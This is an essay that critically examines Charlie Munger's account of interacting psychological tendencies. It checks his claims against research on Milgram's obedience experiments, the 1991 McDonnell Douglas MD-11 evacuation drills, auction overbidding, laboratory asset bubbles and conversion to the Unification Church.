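Grzyb and Dolinski are unconvinced, and several of their objections are good. Pride after the event may be a way of protecting self-esteem. In one of the versions with the most obedience, the experts expected participants to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. When another study presented the experiment as a commercial marketing test, people obeyed just as much as they did for science. Their reply about the fourth prod is weaker. They say it provoked refusals because it broke an explicit promise that participants could leave at any time, but the promise Milgram recorded in 1963 was only that the men could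 keep the money.

Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports on David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recorded sessions. In each shock sequence, the teacher had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. No fully obedient participant followed every step throughout. These participants broke the procedure in an average of 48.4% of their sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, which made a wrong answer almost certain. Participants who eventually refused to continue broke it in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

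Participants devoted to science should have been more careful than that. However, the comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because rule-breaking rose as the protests intensified and then stayed high to the end, and only the obedient participants were present for all of that period. Kaposi and Sumeghy cannot tell from the tapes whether the men were panicking, forgetting or trying not to hear, but they note that the experimenter rarely corrected anybody. His silence about the broken rules is the closest thing in the experiment to Munger's silent bystanders, but because he was in charge, it is an example of authority at least as much as of social proof.

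If engaged followership is even partly right, it changes Munger's reading more than it refutes it. It supports his point about reasons, since he had said at Harvard that the appeal to scientific truth greatly changed people's behaviour. Authority-misinfluence still describes what happened, because people followed a leader who was wrong. But engaged followership challenges Munger's view that such tendencies mostly work automatically and below awareness. Many of Milgram's men argued with the experimenter, asked about the learner's safety and went on in obvious distress, so they knew that something was wrong even if they may not have known why they were obeying.

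## The 1991 airliner evacuation tests

Milgram's experiments took place in a laboratory, and Munger wanted a second example from ordinary life. In the final text of his talk, as published by Stripe Press, he asks himself for a real event that shows several tendencies interacting "in a plausibly diagnosable way", and gives one of his favourite cases. In October 1991 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas tested whether a full load of passengers could get out of its MD-11 airliner within the time the government allowed. The morning test failed and injured people. The company repeated the test that afternoon, but it failed again, injured more people and left one woman permanently paralysed.

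Munger applies his checklist to these tests, so they are a good example of how he meant people to use it. Newspapers and government agencies also wrote about the tests, so readers can check his facts as well as his reasoning.

### Six tendencies in a hangar

Munger starts with reward, saying the company was in a hurry because it couldn't sell the airliner until it passed the test. Doubt-avoidance, the urge to end uncertainty by deciding something, led it to settle on a plan and act on it. The government had asked for a realistic test, and authority-misinfluence led the company to overdo the realism. It used a dark hangar, a lot of old people, flimsy rubber chutes and a cabin some 20 feet above a concrete floor. Inconsistency-avoidance then made the company reluctant to drop the plan. The employees must have felt uneasy on the day of the test, but they saw that colleagues and supervisors were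 not objecting, and social proof "swamped the queasiness".

Munger attributes the company's behaviour after the morning's failure partly to deprival-superreaction. The company stood to lose a lot if it didn't pass on schedule, so it behaved like a gambler who tries to win back a huge loss with one last big bet. He adds that confirmation bias, which isn't numbered on his list, helped it ignore what the morning had shown. His explanation of the case uses six of the 25 tendencies, and he thinks one could probably find more.

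In the earlier Harvard talk, Munger told the same story but named only three causes: authority, commitment and incentives. In the final version he names twice as many, though he adds no new facts about the company's decisions.

### What happened at Long Beach

*Jetliner evacuation tests injure 47, one paralysed* (1991), a New York Times report carried in Stars and Stripes, describes two drills held as McDonnell Douglas sought approval for a 410-seat version of the MD-11. Each drill put 410 passengers and 11 crew into the aircraft in a pitch-black hangar in Long Beach, California, and neither emptied it within the required 90 seconds. The first drill injured at least 11 people, some with broken bones, and the two together injured 47. A 60-year-old woman went down a slide headfirst, apparently hit the floor, and broke her spine. Six other people had fractures, and the remaining 40 had cuts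 and bruises.

Munger recalls about 20 very serious injuries in each drill. His total is close, but he describes cuts and bruises as very serious injuries. He also overstates the number of old people. Most passengers were McDonnell Douglas employees who had volunteered. The rules required a share of older passengers, so another 54 came from local senior centres, for $49 a day. Even if all 54 took part in both drills, they made up only 13% of the passengers in each.

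His mistake about the reward matters more. *Aircraft Evacuation Testing* (1993), a study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the MD-11 was already approved to carry 390 passengers. The company could therefore already sell it, and the test was for approval to carry 20 more. Extra seats were still worth having, and the company badly needed better results. The Seattle Times' *Flying Out Of Turmoil* (1991) reports that by 1989 the parent company had lost patience with more than 20 years of dismal finances at its Douglas Aircraft subsidiary. The company had a real incentive to pass, but far less depended on the test than Munger thought, which weakens the comparison with a desperate gambler.

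### An ordinary number of injuries

A lollapalooza effect is supposed to be an extreme outcome. The drills hurt 47 of 820 passengers, or 5.7%, and the table compares that rate with earlier full-scale tests to show how extreme it was. It uses figures from *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification*, the second chapter of the OTA study, and from *Revision of Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures To Improve Participant Safety* (1995), in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that required the tests, proposed making them safer.

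| Tests | People taking part | Injured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tests, 1972–1980 (OTA) | 2,571 | 166 | 6.5% |
| 12 tests, 1981–1991 (OTA) | 3,761 | 212 | 5.6% |
| 19 tests, 1972–1991 (FAA) | 5,797 | 269 | 4.6% |
| Both MD-11 drills, passengers only | 820 | 47 | 5.7% |
| Both MD-11 drills, including crew | 842 | 47 | 5.6% |

The OTA and FAA totals differ, although both cover 19 tests. The MD-11 drills were typical by the OTA's figures. By the FAA's figures, two drills of this size would hurt about 39 people on average, and an excess of eight could easily be due to chance.

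The OTA's second period may include the MD-11 drills, but excluding them makes almost no difference, leaving 165 injuries among 2,919 people, or 5.7%. The passenger figure also assumes 820 different passengers. FAA rules barred anyone who had taken part in such a test in the previous six months, so the company should have used new people in the afternoon, but it is unclear whether it did. If the same 410 people took part in both drills, as many as 11% of them may have been hurt, though the risk in each drill would still have been 5.7%.

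The MD-11 drills injured a normal number of people, but some of them were hurt unusually badly. Of the 47 injured people, 7 broke bones, or 15%. In the FAA's final rule of the same title (2004), the agency could classify the injuries of 216 people from seven tests, and 13 of them, or 6%, had fractures. If the seven tests include the MD-11 drills, those drills may account for about half of all the fractures.

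The OTA's chapter suggests some physical reasons. The FAA had interpreted its "dark of night" requirement so strictly that the test staff shielded even the glow of the video monitors from the passengers. The company had also combined cabin crews from different countries, and they coordinated poorly. Neither condition depends on what the people who decided to go ahead were thinking.

### Does either drill need a special explanation?

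Munger calls the method "obviously too dangerous" and the plan "near-idiotic", but the method was normal in the industry. The regulations specified the darkness, the mix of ages and the use of no more than half the exits. Manufacturers had run more than 20 full-scale tests since 1969, with over 7,000 volunteers and crew. After the accident at Long Beach, Boeing and Airbus still planned further full-scale tests for 1993. The method was still in use in March 2006, when 873 people left an Airbus A380 by its slides in 78 seconds, according to AeroSafety World (2007).

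The company did what the rules described and what its competitors also did, so explaining its conduct doesn't require a confluence of tendencies inside the company. Munger could reply that the whole industry was following authority and copying itself, and perhaps it was. But he would then have to explain a testing regime that began in 1965, and the uneasy employees in the hangar have little to do with that.

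The second drill is harder to excuse, because by then the company knew that people had broken bones. But the morning's injuries may not have shocked managers as much as Munger imagines. At the OTA's average injury rate of about 6%, a drill with 421 people on board would injure around 25 of them. If the morning drill injured only the 11 people whom the newspaper could count, it was safer than average, and the afternoon drill, with 36 injuries, was worse than average. Managers who knew the history of these tests could have regarded the morning's injuries as normal. That is a grim way to think about volunteers, but it could explain the decision to hold the second drill without anyone having felt a gambler's panic.

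Trying again also made some sense as a way to get approval. The OTA complains that a single test gives no margin of error, since the result depends on how a particular group of people behaves, so a company that fails once may pass the next time with the same aircraft. The company would gain from a pass, while most of the physical risk fell on the volunteers. That incentive might be enough to explain the second drill without the other five tendencies. But the OTA also found that cost and the risk of injury made manufacturers reluctant to run more tests than they had to, so a second full drill on the same day still needs some explanation.

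It also matters when the company decided to hold the afternoon drill. If McDonnell Douglas followed the six-month rule, it needed another 410 passengers, whom it could hardly have recruited between the two drills. It probably had them ready in case the first drill failed. In that case, the managers went ahead with a drill they had already arranged, rather than deciding at midday to take a reckless new risk. Inconsistency-avoidance explains that quite well, and better than deprival-superreaction does. Munger's Harvard version, in which the company "of course" scheduled another drill for the afternoon, is consistent with a decision made either before or after the first drill.

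Munger offers no evidence of doubt-avoidance or social proof beyond the outcome. He quotes no employee who felt uneasy but kept quiet because everyone else did. Such employees may well have existed, and an investigator could have interviewed them.

### The safer options

Munger's claim that the company should have found another way is better supported. The FAA's *Certification and Operations* (1981) reported that the agency had already granted over a hundred exemptions from evacuation demonstrations, and that these had reduced injuries without making passengers less safe. Since 1967, manufacturers had been able to use analysis to support a seating increase of less than 5%. The MD-11's increase, from 390 to 410, was 5.1%. From 1978, the FAA could also accept analysis combined with tests of individual components for larger increases.

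McDonnell Douglas may have had a practical reason not to rely on analysis. In 1984 Boeing used analysis to win approval from an FAA office for closing off a pair of exits on some of its 747s. Flight attendants' unions protested, Congress held a hearing, and the head of the FAA announced that he disapproved of the change. McDonnell Douglas may have concluded that a live test was a surer way to win approval, though it was not safer for the passengers taking part.

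FAA guidance from 1989 also let manufacturers replace participants over 60, the group most prone to injury, with more people aged 51 to 60. Taking this precaution would not have excluded the woman who was paralysed, because she was 60.

Later events support Munger better. According to McDonnell Douglas staff, California's workplace-safety agency refused to let the company repeat the test with slides in total darkness. The company then ran ten trials with 100 people each to measure how quickly passengers could get through the doors, and calculated that 62 seconds with ramps or level platforms was equivalent to 90 seconds with slides. In December 1992 a full load of passengers got out in 56 seconds. The whole programme caused four minimal injuries, and the FAA approved the 410-seat aircraft.

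So the company was able to develop a much safer test within 14 months, after an outside agency had forbidden the old method. The ban was the sort of antidote Munger liked, because the agency had no stake in the company's schedule. However, the OTA points out that the new test reveals little about how a new arrangement of slides will perform, and passengers in a real emergency will have to use the slides.

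The FAA's 1995 proposal contains perhaps the best evidence for a broader version of Munger's argument. The agency wanted to allow a faint light outside the aircraft, so that the person in charge could see trouble and stop the test sooner. It also wanted to let manufacturers inflate the slides beforehand, since at least two people had left an aircraft before the slide was ready. It estimated the extra cost at about $1,100 per aircraft certification, compared with $6,900 for an average minor injury. The FAA adopted these changes only in 2004, 37 years after it first required manufacturers to run the tests. The industry took so long to make such a cheap improvement that it had probably become used to a danger it should have questioned. Munger's remarks about authority and habit explain that delay better than they explain what happened on the afternoon of 26 October 1991.

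### How many tendencies is six?

Munger thought the overlap between his tendencies "matters only moderately". He is right about checklists, since a pilot loses little by checking the fuel twice. But overlap matters much more for the lollapalooza effect, which requires separate causes. In the airliner case, inconsistency-avoidance, confirmation bias and deprival-superreaction all explain why the company carried on with the tests after the morning, and they may be three separate forces or the same force described in three ways.

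Psychologists disagree widely about how many biases there are. *Relevance theory for mapping cognitive biases in fact-checking* mentions a review that started from a list of 221. By contrast, Aileen Oeberst and Roland Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, argue that many biases come from a few basic beliefs, combined with a general tendency to process information in ways that fit existing beliefs. For example, someone who believes "I make correct assessments of the world" will tend to think that other people are biased and that balanced news coverage is hostile to their side. Researchers usually treat these as separate biases, but Oeberst and Imhoff attribute them to the same belief and mechanism.

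Their paper is a theoretical proposal, but researchers can test one of its consequences. If the shared mechanism is real, an exercise that makes people consider the opposite of what they believe should weaken several biases at once. That result would support Munger's antidotes but cast doubt on his count of separate biases.

*Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* offers a different simplification, treating many biases as errors in how people weigh new evidence against existing beliefs. It attributes confirmation bias, persistence of beliefs and preference for the status quo to giving the earlier belief too much weight. On that view, much of Munger's explanation of the second drill reduces to a single error. This theory is flexible too, because it attributes other biases to giving new evidence too much weight, so someone would have to say in advance which error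 to expect at Long Beach.

### Knowing how it ended

Munger learned about the drills because they ended badly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how much knowing an outcome can affect judgement. He gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who were told none, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The ending also affected which facts in the description they thought were important. This effect, called hindsight bias, may well be why the concrete floor and the old people stand out so clearly in Munger's account, though both would have been there even if everyone had walked away with only bruises.

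Laura Zwaan and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment very close to what Munger did. In *Is Bias in the Eye of the Beholder?*, they asked doctors to look for cognitive biases in descriptions of how other doctors had reached a diagnosis. Each case had two versions, identical except for an ending that implied the diagnosis was right or wrong. The doctors reading the cases found about twice as many biases when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis, and they barely agreed with one another about which biases were present.

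The doctors were interested in diagnostic error, so unfamiliarity with the subject is not a good excuse. If they could find extra biases in the same reasoning because of its last line, Munger could have found extra tendencies at McDonnell Douglas because a woman broke her spine. This doesn't show that he was wrong about any particular tendency, but it makes the length of his list poor evidence of how many were at work.

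### A prediction that could fail

If the company had sent everybody home at noon, Munger's list could have explained that just as easily. Fear of lawsuits would be punishment-superresponse, the sight of broken bones would be availability-misweighing, and a quick decision to stop would be doubt-avoidance. If one supervisor had objected and the others had joined in, that would be social proof. Because the list can account for both holding the second drill and cancelling it, it doesn't explain why the company chose one over the other.

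*A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* similarly criticises academic theories that blame biases on people's limited mental capacity, because researchers often infer the limit from the biases and then use it to explain them. Munger's argument about the silent employees is circular in the same way. He infers from the continued drill that social proof overcame their unease, and then uses social proof to explain why the drill continued.

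To test the list, researchers would have to write down a prediction before knowing the result. They could take a large set of cases in which an organisation's first attempt at something failed and hurt people, and ask whether it tried again without changing the method. Two raters who didn't know what happened next would use fixed criteria to mark which tendencies were present in each case. They might mark reward only if a payment or a delivery depended on the date, and social proof only if people had met to discuss the risk and nobody had objected. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand which overlapping tendencies to count as one.

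Munger's account predicts that organisations with four or five tendencies present will repeat the attempt more often than those with one or two. The number of tendencies should also predict repeat attempts better than the size of the incentive alone. If it doesn't, or if the raters can't agree on which tendencies are present, the count is of little use. A claim that the tendencies multiply would need still more, including a choice of scale. Far too few evacuation tests have failed for such a study, so the cases would have to come from several industries.

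Predictions of this kind sometimes fail. *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating* predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that confirmation bias would dominate how people revise their impressions from day to day. The results contradicted this, and the researchers had to look for a different pattern. Without the written prediction, they could easily have presented whichever bias they found as the one they had expected.

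Munger says the airliner case demonstrates the usefulness of his system "when used in a checklist mode", but he applied it years after the event. Someone at Long Beach who went through the list at midday might have asked who stood to gain from another drill and who was likely to get hurt. Researchers can learn whether such questions change what people do only from trials of checklists used before a decision, such as those in medicine.

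## Bidding in open auctions

Auctions are easier to study than the airliner drills, which happened once and can't be rerun with one tendency removed. Researchers can stage as many auctions as they like, and the outcome is a price. Munger also made a fairly exact claim about open-outcry auctions, where people call out rising bids in front of one another. He thought social proof first convinces a bidder that somebody else's last bid was reasonable, and deprival-superreaction then pushes him to top it. In the talk that Stripe Press published, he says the best antidote is Warren Buffett's rule of not going to such auctions.

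### Anna and the clock

Suppose Anna thinks an antique clock is worth $400 and is leading at that price when Ben starts bidding against her in $10 steps. Suppose also that two of Munger's tendencies affect her. Social proof moves her estimate halfway from $400 to Ben's latest bid, and deprival-superreaction makes her willing to pay $40 more than her estimate because the clock was nearly hers a moment ago.

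Ben bids $410. Anna now thinks the clock is worth $405 and would bid up to $445, so she bids $420. Ben bids $430, her limit rises to $455, and she bids $440. Ben bids $450, her limit rises to $465, and she bids $460. Ben bids $470, her limit rises to $475, and she stops because the next bid would be $480.

| Tendencies at work | Anna's highest bid |
|---|---|
| Neither | $400 |
| Social proof only | $400 |
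| Deprival-superreaction only | $440 |
| Both | $460 |

Social proof alone doesn't raise Anna's highest bid here, because her estimate moves only halfway towards a rival's price and so stays below it. Once she also hates to lose the clock, social proof adds another $20 to her highest bid. If bids could rise by pennies, she would drop out at L/(1 − s) above her first estimate, where L is the premium she would pay to avoid losing and s is the share of the gap between her first estimate and the rival's price that social proof closes. Social proof therefore doubles the premium when s is one half and multiplies it by ten when s is nine tenths.

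So Munger's two tendencies could have a combined effect greater than the sum of their separate effects, for quite a mundane reason. But if Ben's presence raised Anna's estimate once, by a fixed amount, the two effects would just add.

Anna can reasonably learn from Ben's bid if he deals in clocks, because his bid is then good evidence of what the clock is worth. But if Ben is also learning from Anna, each of them is treating the other's bid as independent evidence when it partly reflects their own last bid.

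### Two pressures in the laboratory

Heyman, Orhun and Ariely (2004), in *Auction fever*, studied two influences close to Munger's pair, the presence of opponents and quasi-endowment. *Bidding Wars in Internet Auctions* describes quasi-endowment as a sense of ownership that bidders develop during the auction. (The ordinary endowment effect is that people ask more for a thing they own than they would have paid to get it.) Heyman and colleagues ran one experimental auction with hypothetical bids and another with real money. They varied how many rounds people took part in, according to *Power of touch*, a study of how handling an object affects its value to the person holding it. They concluded that both opponents and quasi-endowment influenced the bids. This supports Munger's choice of influences, but one would also see this result if the two effects merely added together.

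Adam, Krämer and Müller (2015), in *Auction Fever!*, ran a full factorial experiment on two pressures, hurry and human rivals. Each of 240 students bid in 15 auctions with three bidders. A clock raised the price by one unit, worth 20 euro cents, either every half-second or every five seconds, and bidders could only stay in or drop out. The prize had the same value for all three, somewhere between 46 and 95 units, and nobody learned the figure until the end. Some students bid against other students, and the rest bid against computers that replayed bids from the human auctions.

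| Average final price, in units | Slow clock | Fast clock |
|---|---|---|
| Computer rivals | 68.14 | 68.68 |
| Human rivals | 68.51 | 70.53 |

The fast clock alone added 0.54 units and human rivals alone added 0.37, so adding the two effects predicts a price of 69.05 when both are present. The actual price was 70.53. The choice of scale hardly matters here, unlike with Milgram's percentages, because multiplying such small effects gives the same prediction as adding them. The interaction was statistically significant, but the same six people met repeatedly within each session, so there were fewer independent observations than auctions.

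This result is super-additive, but the effect is worth only 30 cents. Even under both pressures, the average price only reached the prize's average value of 70.5 units, so the students gave up the profit they could have expected but on the whole didn't overpay. Their bids against human rivals on the fast clock rose gradually from auction to auction, so practice wasn't correcting the problem. Adam and colleagues also found that heart rates rose both when the clock was fast and when the rivals were human, but a faster heart rate accounted for only about 16% of the fast clock's effect on bids against humans.

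In a follow-up with 216 students, the super-additivity disappeared. All participants now had human rivals, and the researchers varied whether those rivals were anonymous or had nicknames and avatars. The clock moved either every five seconds or at intervals of at least 25 seconds. The faster clock raised prices by 1.3 units, nicknames and avatars raised them by 0.8, and the combined effect was the sum of the two.

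Neither experiment tests Munger's combination of social proof and deprival-superreaction, because all the bidders had the same information about the prize and so had nothing to learn from a rival's bid. The follow-up does provide some evidence against deprival-superreaction. Students who said they badly wanted to win bid more, but fear of losing made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for the desire to win. On an 11-point scale, students rated their joy at winning at 8.1 and their frustration at losing at 4.7. Perhaps people who drop out of a rising auction have already accepted losing.

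*Why are open ascending auctions popular?* (Offerman, Romagnoli and Ziegler, 2020) reports the experiment closest to the auctions Buffett avoids. Each bidder received a private hint about the value of a prize that was worth the same to everyone, about €25. The experiment compared three formats. In the first, the price rose on a clock and bidders could not see when rivals dropped out. The second used the same clock but showed the departures, so bidders could learn from each other. In the third, the oral outcry format, bidders named their own bids, could jump far above the last one, and provisionally held the prize while they led.

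Showing bidders when others dropped out made little difference to the seller's revenue. The oral outcry auction raised the most, and Offerman and colleagues attribute the extra revenue to quasi-endowment and rash jump bids. Participants whose questionnaire answers showed a strong endowment effect tended to stay in too long and earned much less. This is good evidence for the deprival part of Munger's account. The evidence for the social-proof part is weaker, because bidders in the outcry auction made even less use of the information in other people's bids than bidders in the clock auction did.

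The experiment doesn't show whether the two halves strengthen each other. Testing that would require a fourth format in which people hold the prize provisionally but learn nothing from their rivals. Jump bidding also appeared together with provisional ownership, and impatience may explain it better than fear of loss. Offerman and colleagues cite a historical example from AD 193, when the praetorian guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the Roman empire. Sulpicianus had bid 20,000 sesterces per soldier when Julianus jumped to 25,000. Julianus failed to pay and was murdered after reigning for 66 days.

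### Painted cows and a board game

Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) studied live and internet auctions in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*. They theorise that rivalry and time pressure excite bidders, and that this excitement impairs their judgement and leads them to bid above their own limits. Ku's earlier *Auctions and Auction Fever* also defines auction fever as bidding over a limit chosen beforehand. It compares estimates with final prices for the painted cows that Chicago auctioned live and online.

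Prices above an estimate are weak evidence of auction fever. The cows were sculptures sold for charity, so buyers might have been generous or wanted publicity, and the estimate might have been poor. Bidding past one's own limit is better evidence, but a bidder may have a good reason to do so after learning something from the other bids. Researchers need an item that sells elsewhere at a known price.

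*The Bidder's Curse* (Lee and Malmendier, 2007) compared auction prices on eBay with fixed prices for the same items on the same site. For seven months in 2004, two retailers continuously offered new copies of the board game Cashflow 101 at a fixed price of $129.95, later $139.95, while other sellers auctioned it. A search for the game showed both kinds of listing together. The final price exceeded the fixed price in 42% of the auctions, or 73% with shipping included. In more than a quarter of the auctions, it did so by over $10. In a broader sample of 1,929 auctions, from electronics to sports equipment, 48% ended above the fixed price.

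Only 17% of the game's bidders ever bid above the fixed price, but an auction favours them because the item goes to whoever bids most. On eBay the winner pays roughly the second-highest bid, so two overbidders are enough to push the price above the fixed price. If each bidder has a 17% chance of being an overbidder, an auction with eight bidders will attract at least two of them about 41% of the time. A market can therefore produce an extreme result while most of the people in it behave sensibly. Munger tended to explain such results by a typical person's psychology, but the selection of bidders explains much of this one.

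Lee and Malmendier also looked for quasi-endowment. If it were driving the overbidding, people who had spent longer in an auction, or longer in the lead, should have overbid more, but they found no sign of this. Experienced and inexperienced bidders overbid equally often. The explanation with the most direct support was that people failed to notice the fixed price, or forgot it after eBay told them they had been outbid. An auction was less likely to receive a bid when a fixed-price listing appeared close to it on the screen. Lee and Malmendier don't rule out other causes, and an outbid notice could trigger both forgetfulness and a wish to get the item back.

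The inference depends on ruling out ordinary reasons for paying more. A rational buyer might occasionally exceed the fixed price if switching to the fixed-price offer is a nuisance or the offer might vanish, but in Lee and Malmendier's model the expected auction price should still be below the fixed price. Malmendier and Lee (2011) therefore concluded in the published version, *The Bidder's Curse*, that standard behaviour could not explain the results. In a comment with the same title in the same journal, Schneider (2016) used their data and new eBay data to argue that a key condition for this conclusion may not have held, and that the overbidding is compatible with standard behaviour. The high prices are not in doubt, but they are poor evidence for any particular tendency.

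### Overpaying calmly

A bidder can also lose money without getting excited. Suppose five companies bid for an oil lease that is worth $100 million to any of them, though none of them knows this. Their geologists estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million, so the average estimate is exactly right.

If each company submits a sealed bid equal to its estimate and the winner pays its own bid, the most optimistic company pays $120 million and loses $20 million. In an open auction where each company stays until the price reaches its estimate, the last rival leaves at $110 million, so the winner loses about $10 million. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it happens because the winner tends to be the company that overestimated the value most.

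To avoid the winner's curse, each company should assume that its estimate is the highest of the five and lower its bid accordingly. With more rivals, the highest estimate will usually be further from the true value, so the company should subtract more. Many people don't subtract enough. Students in experiments regularly bid too much, and Offerman and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which construction professionals did no better.

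Open bidding can help with this. The company with the $120 million estimate can watch its rivals drop out at $80, $90 and $100 million and begin to doubt its geologist's estimate. In a 1996 experiment by Dan Levin and colleagues, inexperienced bidders paid more in sealed auctions than in open clock auctions, though the gap disappeared and sometimes reversed as they gained experience. Someone who follows Buffett's rule by submitting sealed bids instead may face a worse danger than the one they avoid.

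The winner's curse can arise only when the prize's value is uncertain and the same for everyone. When the experimenter tells each person what the prize is worth to them, people again bid well in open auctions. Lee and Malmendier note that laboratory bidders overbid heavily and persistently in sealed second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In the ascending auctions that John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin ran in 1987, overbidding was smaller and didn't last.

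A plausible reason is that the sealed format hides the mistake. Someone who bids $55 for a prize worth $50 to her loses money only if the next-highest bid falls between those figures, so she usually avoids a loss. On a rising clock, she sees the price pass $50 and has to decide whether to keep bidding, knowing she will lose money if she wins.

This is evidence against any general claim that open bidding makes people reckless. It is weaker evidence against Munger, because these experiments remove both of the causes he proposes. Bidders who know exactly what the prize is worth don't need social proof, and bidders in a clock auction have no lead to lose. In the outcry auction of Offerman and colleagues, where bidders could hold the lead, they overbid.

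Stakes may matter too. In field data and a laboratory experiment, auction fever became less common as the items became more valuable, so it may be less of a risk when bidding on a company than on a gift card. Still, Buffett's rule of staying away works without knowing why a bidder would have overpaid in those auctions, whether from fever, forgetfulness or a geologist's overly optimistic estimate. The drawback is that the bidder also misses any bargains there.

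### How solid is loss aversion?

Deprival-superreaction includes loss aversion, the finding that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The finding has held up rather well during psychology's recent run of failed replications. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues again asked the classic questions about risky choices, this time of 4,098 people in 19 countries, and most of the original patterns reappeared, though some were weaker. In 2024 Alexander Brown and colleagues pooled 607 estimates of loss aversion and found that people weigh losses nearly twice as heavily as gains. Critics such as David Gal and Derek Rucker argue that the effect depends so much on the setting that psychologists shouldn't treat it as a general law.

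Most of this evidence concerns gambles over money and reveals little about near misses, the part of Munger's tendency that matters most in auctions. The endowment effect also has a rival explanation. Owners may ask high prices because they don't want to sell below the market rate, rather than because it pains them to part with their mugs.

Loss aversion can work against rivalry, although in Munger's account of auctions the two always push bids in the same direction. A bidder who expects to win gets attached to the prize, and each additional rival makes winning less likely, so a crowd may weaken the attachment. *Loss Aversion and Competition in Vickrey Auctions* tested this in sealed second-price auctions. When the number of rivals for a real object rose, some people bid more and others bid less, but the cuts were larger than the increases. When the prize had a fixed cash value, the number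 of rivals made no difference to bids.

### Paying A + B for A

Munger's other example of bad bidding comes from a laboratory market. He had heard that Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, got clever students to pay A + B dollars for a security they knew would turn into A dollars by the end of the day. They paid this because they hoped to sell it to another student for more before then.

In *Taxi Drivers and Beauty Contests*, Camerer (1997) discusses John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick. A buyer who reasons like these readers can know exactly what a security is worth and still pay more. Social proof, by contrast, would change his view of its worth.

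Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published the best-known experiment of this type in 1988. In one version, an asset paid an average dividend of 24 cents in each of 15 periods and then became worthless. Participants knew that its expected value therefore started at $3.60 and fell by 24 cents a period. Prices often started below this value, climbed far above it, stayed high while it fell, and crashed towards the end.

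Resale can't be the whole explanation for bubbles. In 2001 Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott reported that bubbles formed even in markets where buyers could not resell. Some participants evidently made plain mistakes. Trading fell when the researchers gave participants a second market, so some may also have traded because they had nothing else to do.

When the same people trade again under the same conditions, the bubble is usually smaller, and by the third round prices tend to stay close to the expected value. Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues found in 2005 that bubbles shrank even when only a third of the traders had been through it before. That fits Munger's hope that people who understand a tendency can resist it.

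But the lesson seems rather specific to the market where traders learned it. In 2008 Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Vernon Smith gave experienced traders more cash and a riskier dividend, and the bubble came back. Selection also affects who stays in real markets. Other researchers filled markets with the most extreme earners from earlier rounds, who had typically come from the markets with the biggest bubbles, and mispricing got worse.

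## Conversion to cults

Munger became curious about cults before he had opened a psychology textbook. Some time after he began practising law, he started to wonder how destructive cults could take tolerably normal people, turn many of them into "brainwashed zombies" over one long weekend, and then keep them that way indefinitely. In the Stripe Press text, he says he resolved to find the answer by general reading and "much musing".

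In asking this, Munger assumed that cults convert a large share of the people they work on within a few days, and that the converts stay. Researchers had tested both assumptions with head counts well before he gave his talks. In the Unification Church, the group he used as his example, most of the people the church worked on did not convert, and most converts later left.

### Munger's answer

The Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. At Harvard, Munger said of the church's conversion methods, "boy do they work", and credited Moon with combining four or five tendencies. He didn't name them, but scattered remarks in the final text suggest which ones he meant.

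He thought the worst cults copied crooked salesmen, such as those who sell swampland to schoolteachers. The salesman isolates his targets, so that the only people they can take their cue from are his colleagues and whoever has already bought. He also puts them under stress, often by tiring them out, because people under stress rely more on social proof. (Munger says one cult used rattlesnakes for this.)

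Small commitments come next. Munger believed that Chinese captors in the Korean War changed prisoners' views mainly by moving them one small step at a time, and that this often worked better than torture. A recruit who has given up a lot for a new identity has a motive to believe the sacrifice was worthwhile, and one who preaches to others becomes more convinced himself. Liking helps too, since people overlook the faults of those they like and go along with their wishes.

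On this account, much of the effect of isolation and stress comes from strengthening social proof. That would make the combined effect of the three pressures greater than the sum of their separate effects, though Munger offers no figures.

Former members of the Unification Church describe much of this. Chris, whose story appeared in The New York Review of Books, became a full-time member within six weeks of his first dinner with the group. He learned "love-bombing", winning over recruits with flattery and a constant smile. He recruited or sold flowers for seventeen hours at a stretch, spent at least three more on prayer, chanting and Moon's sayings, and was always exhausted. Eric, a former recruit whom The Harvard Crimson interviewed in 1977, stayed on a farm with the friendly "Creative Community Project" and learned only on about the fifth day that it was the Unification Church. By then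 he was enjoying himself too much to want to admit that anything was wrong.

Both stories fit Munger's list of tendencies better than they fit his account of conversion over a long weekend. Chris took weeks to join, and those seventeen-hour days came afterwards, so they could have helped to keep him in the group but didn't convert him. Eric got out by phoning a friend and asking to be picked up.

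### Pavlov's dogs and "snapping"

Small steps should change a person gradually, so Munger looked to Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist famous for training dogs to salivate at a signal, to explain sudden changes, such as a child's love for its parents turning into hatred. As Munger tells it, a flood in Leningrad in the 1920s trapped many of Pavlov's dogs in their cages, with almost no air between their noses and the cage tops. When the water went down, Pavlov noticed that many of them had lost their trained habits, and that one dog that had liked its trainer now disliked him. Pavlov spent the rest of his life giving dogs nervous breakdowns and trying to reverse them.

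Munger took four findings from this work. Pavlov could sort dogs by how easily they would break down. The dogs that were hardest to break were also the hardest to restore. Any dog would break under enough stress. And Pavlov could reverse a breakdown only by putting the dog under stress again.

Munger got all this second-hand from a psychiatrist's popular paperback, most likely William Sargant's *Battle for the Mind* (1957). The dean of a medical school once asked him whether other researchers could repeat the experiments. Munger told the story as an example of ignorance, but the dean's question was a good one.

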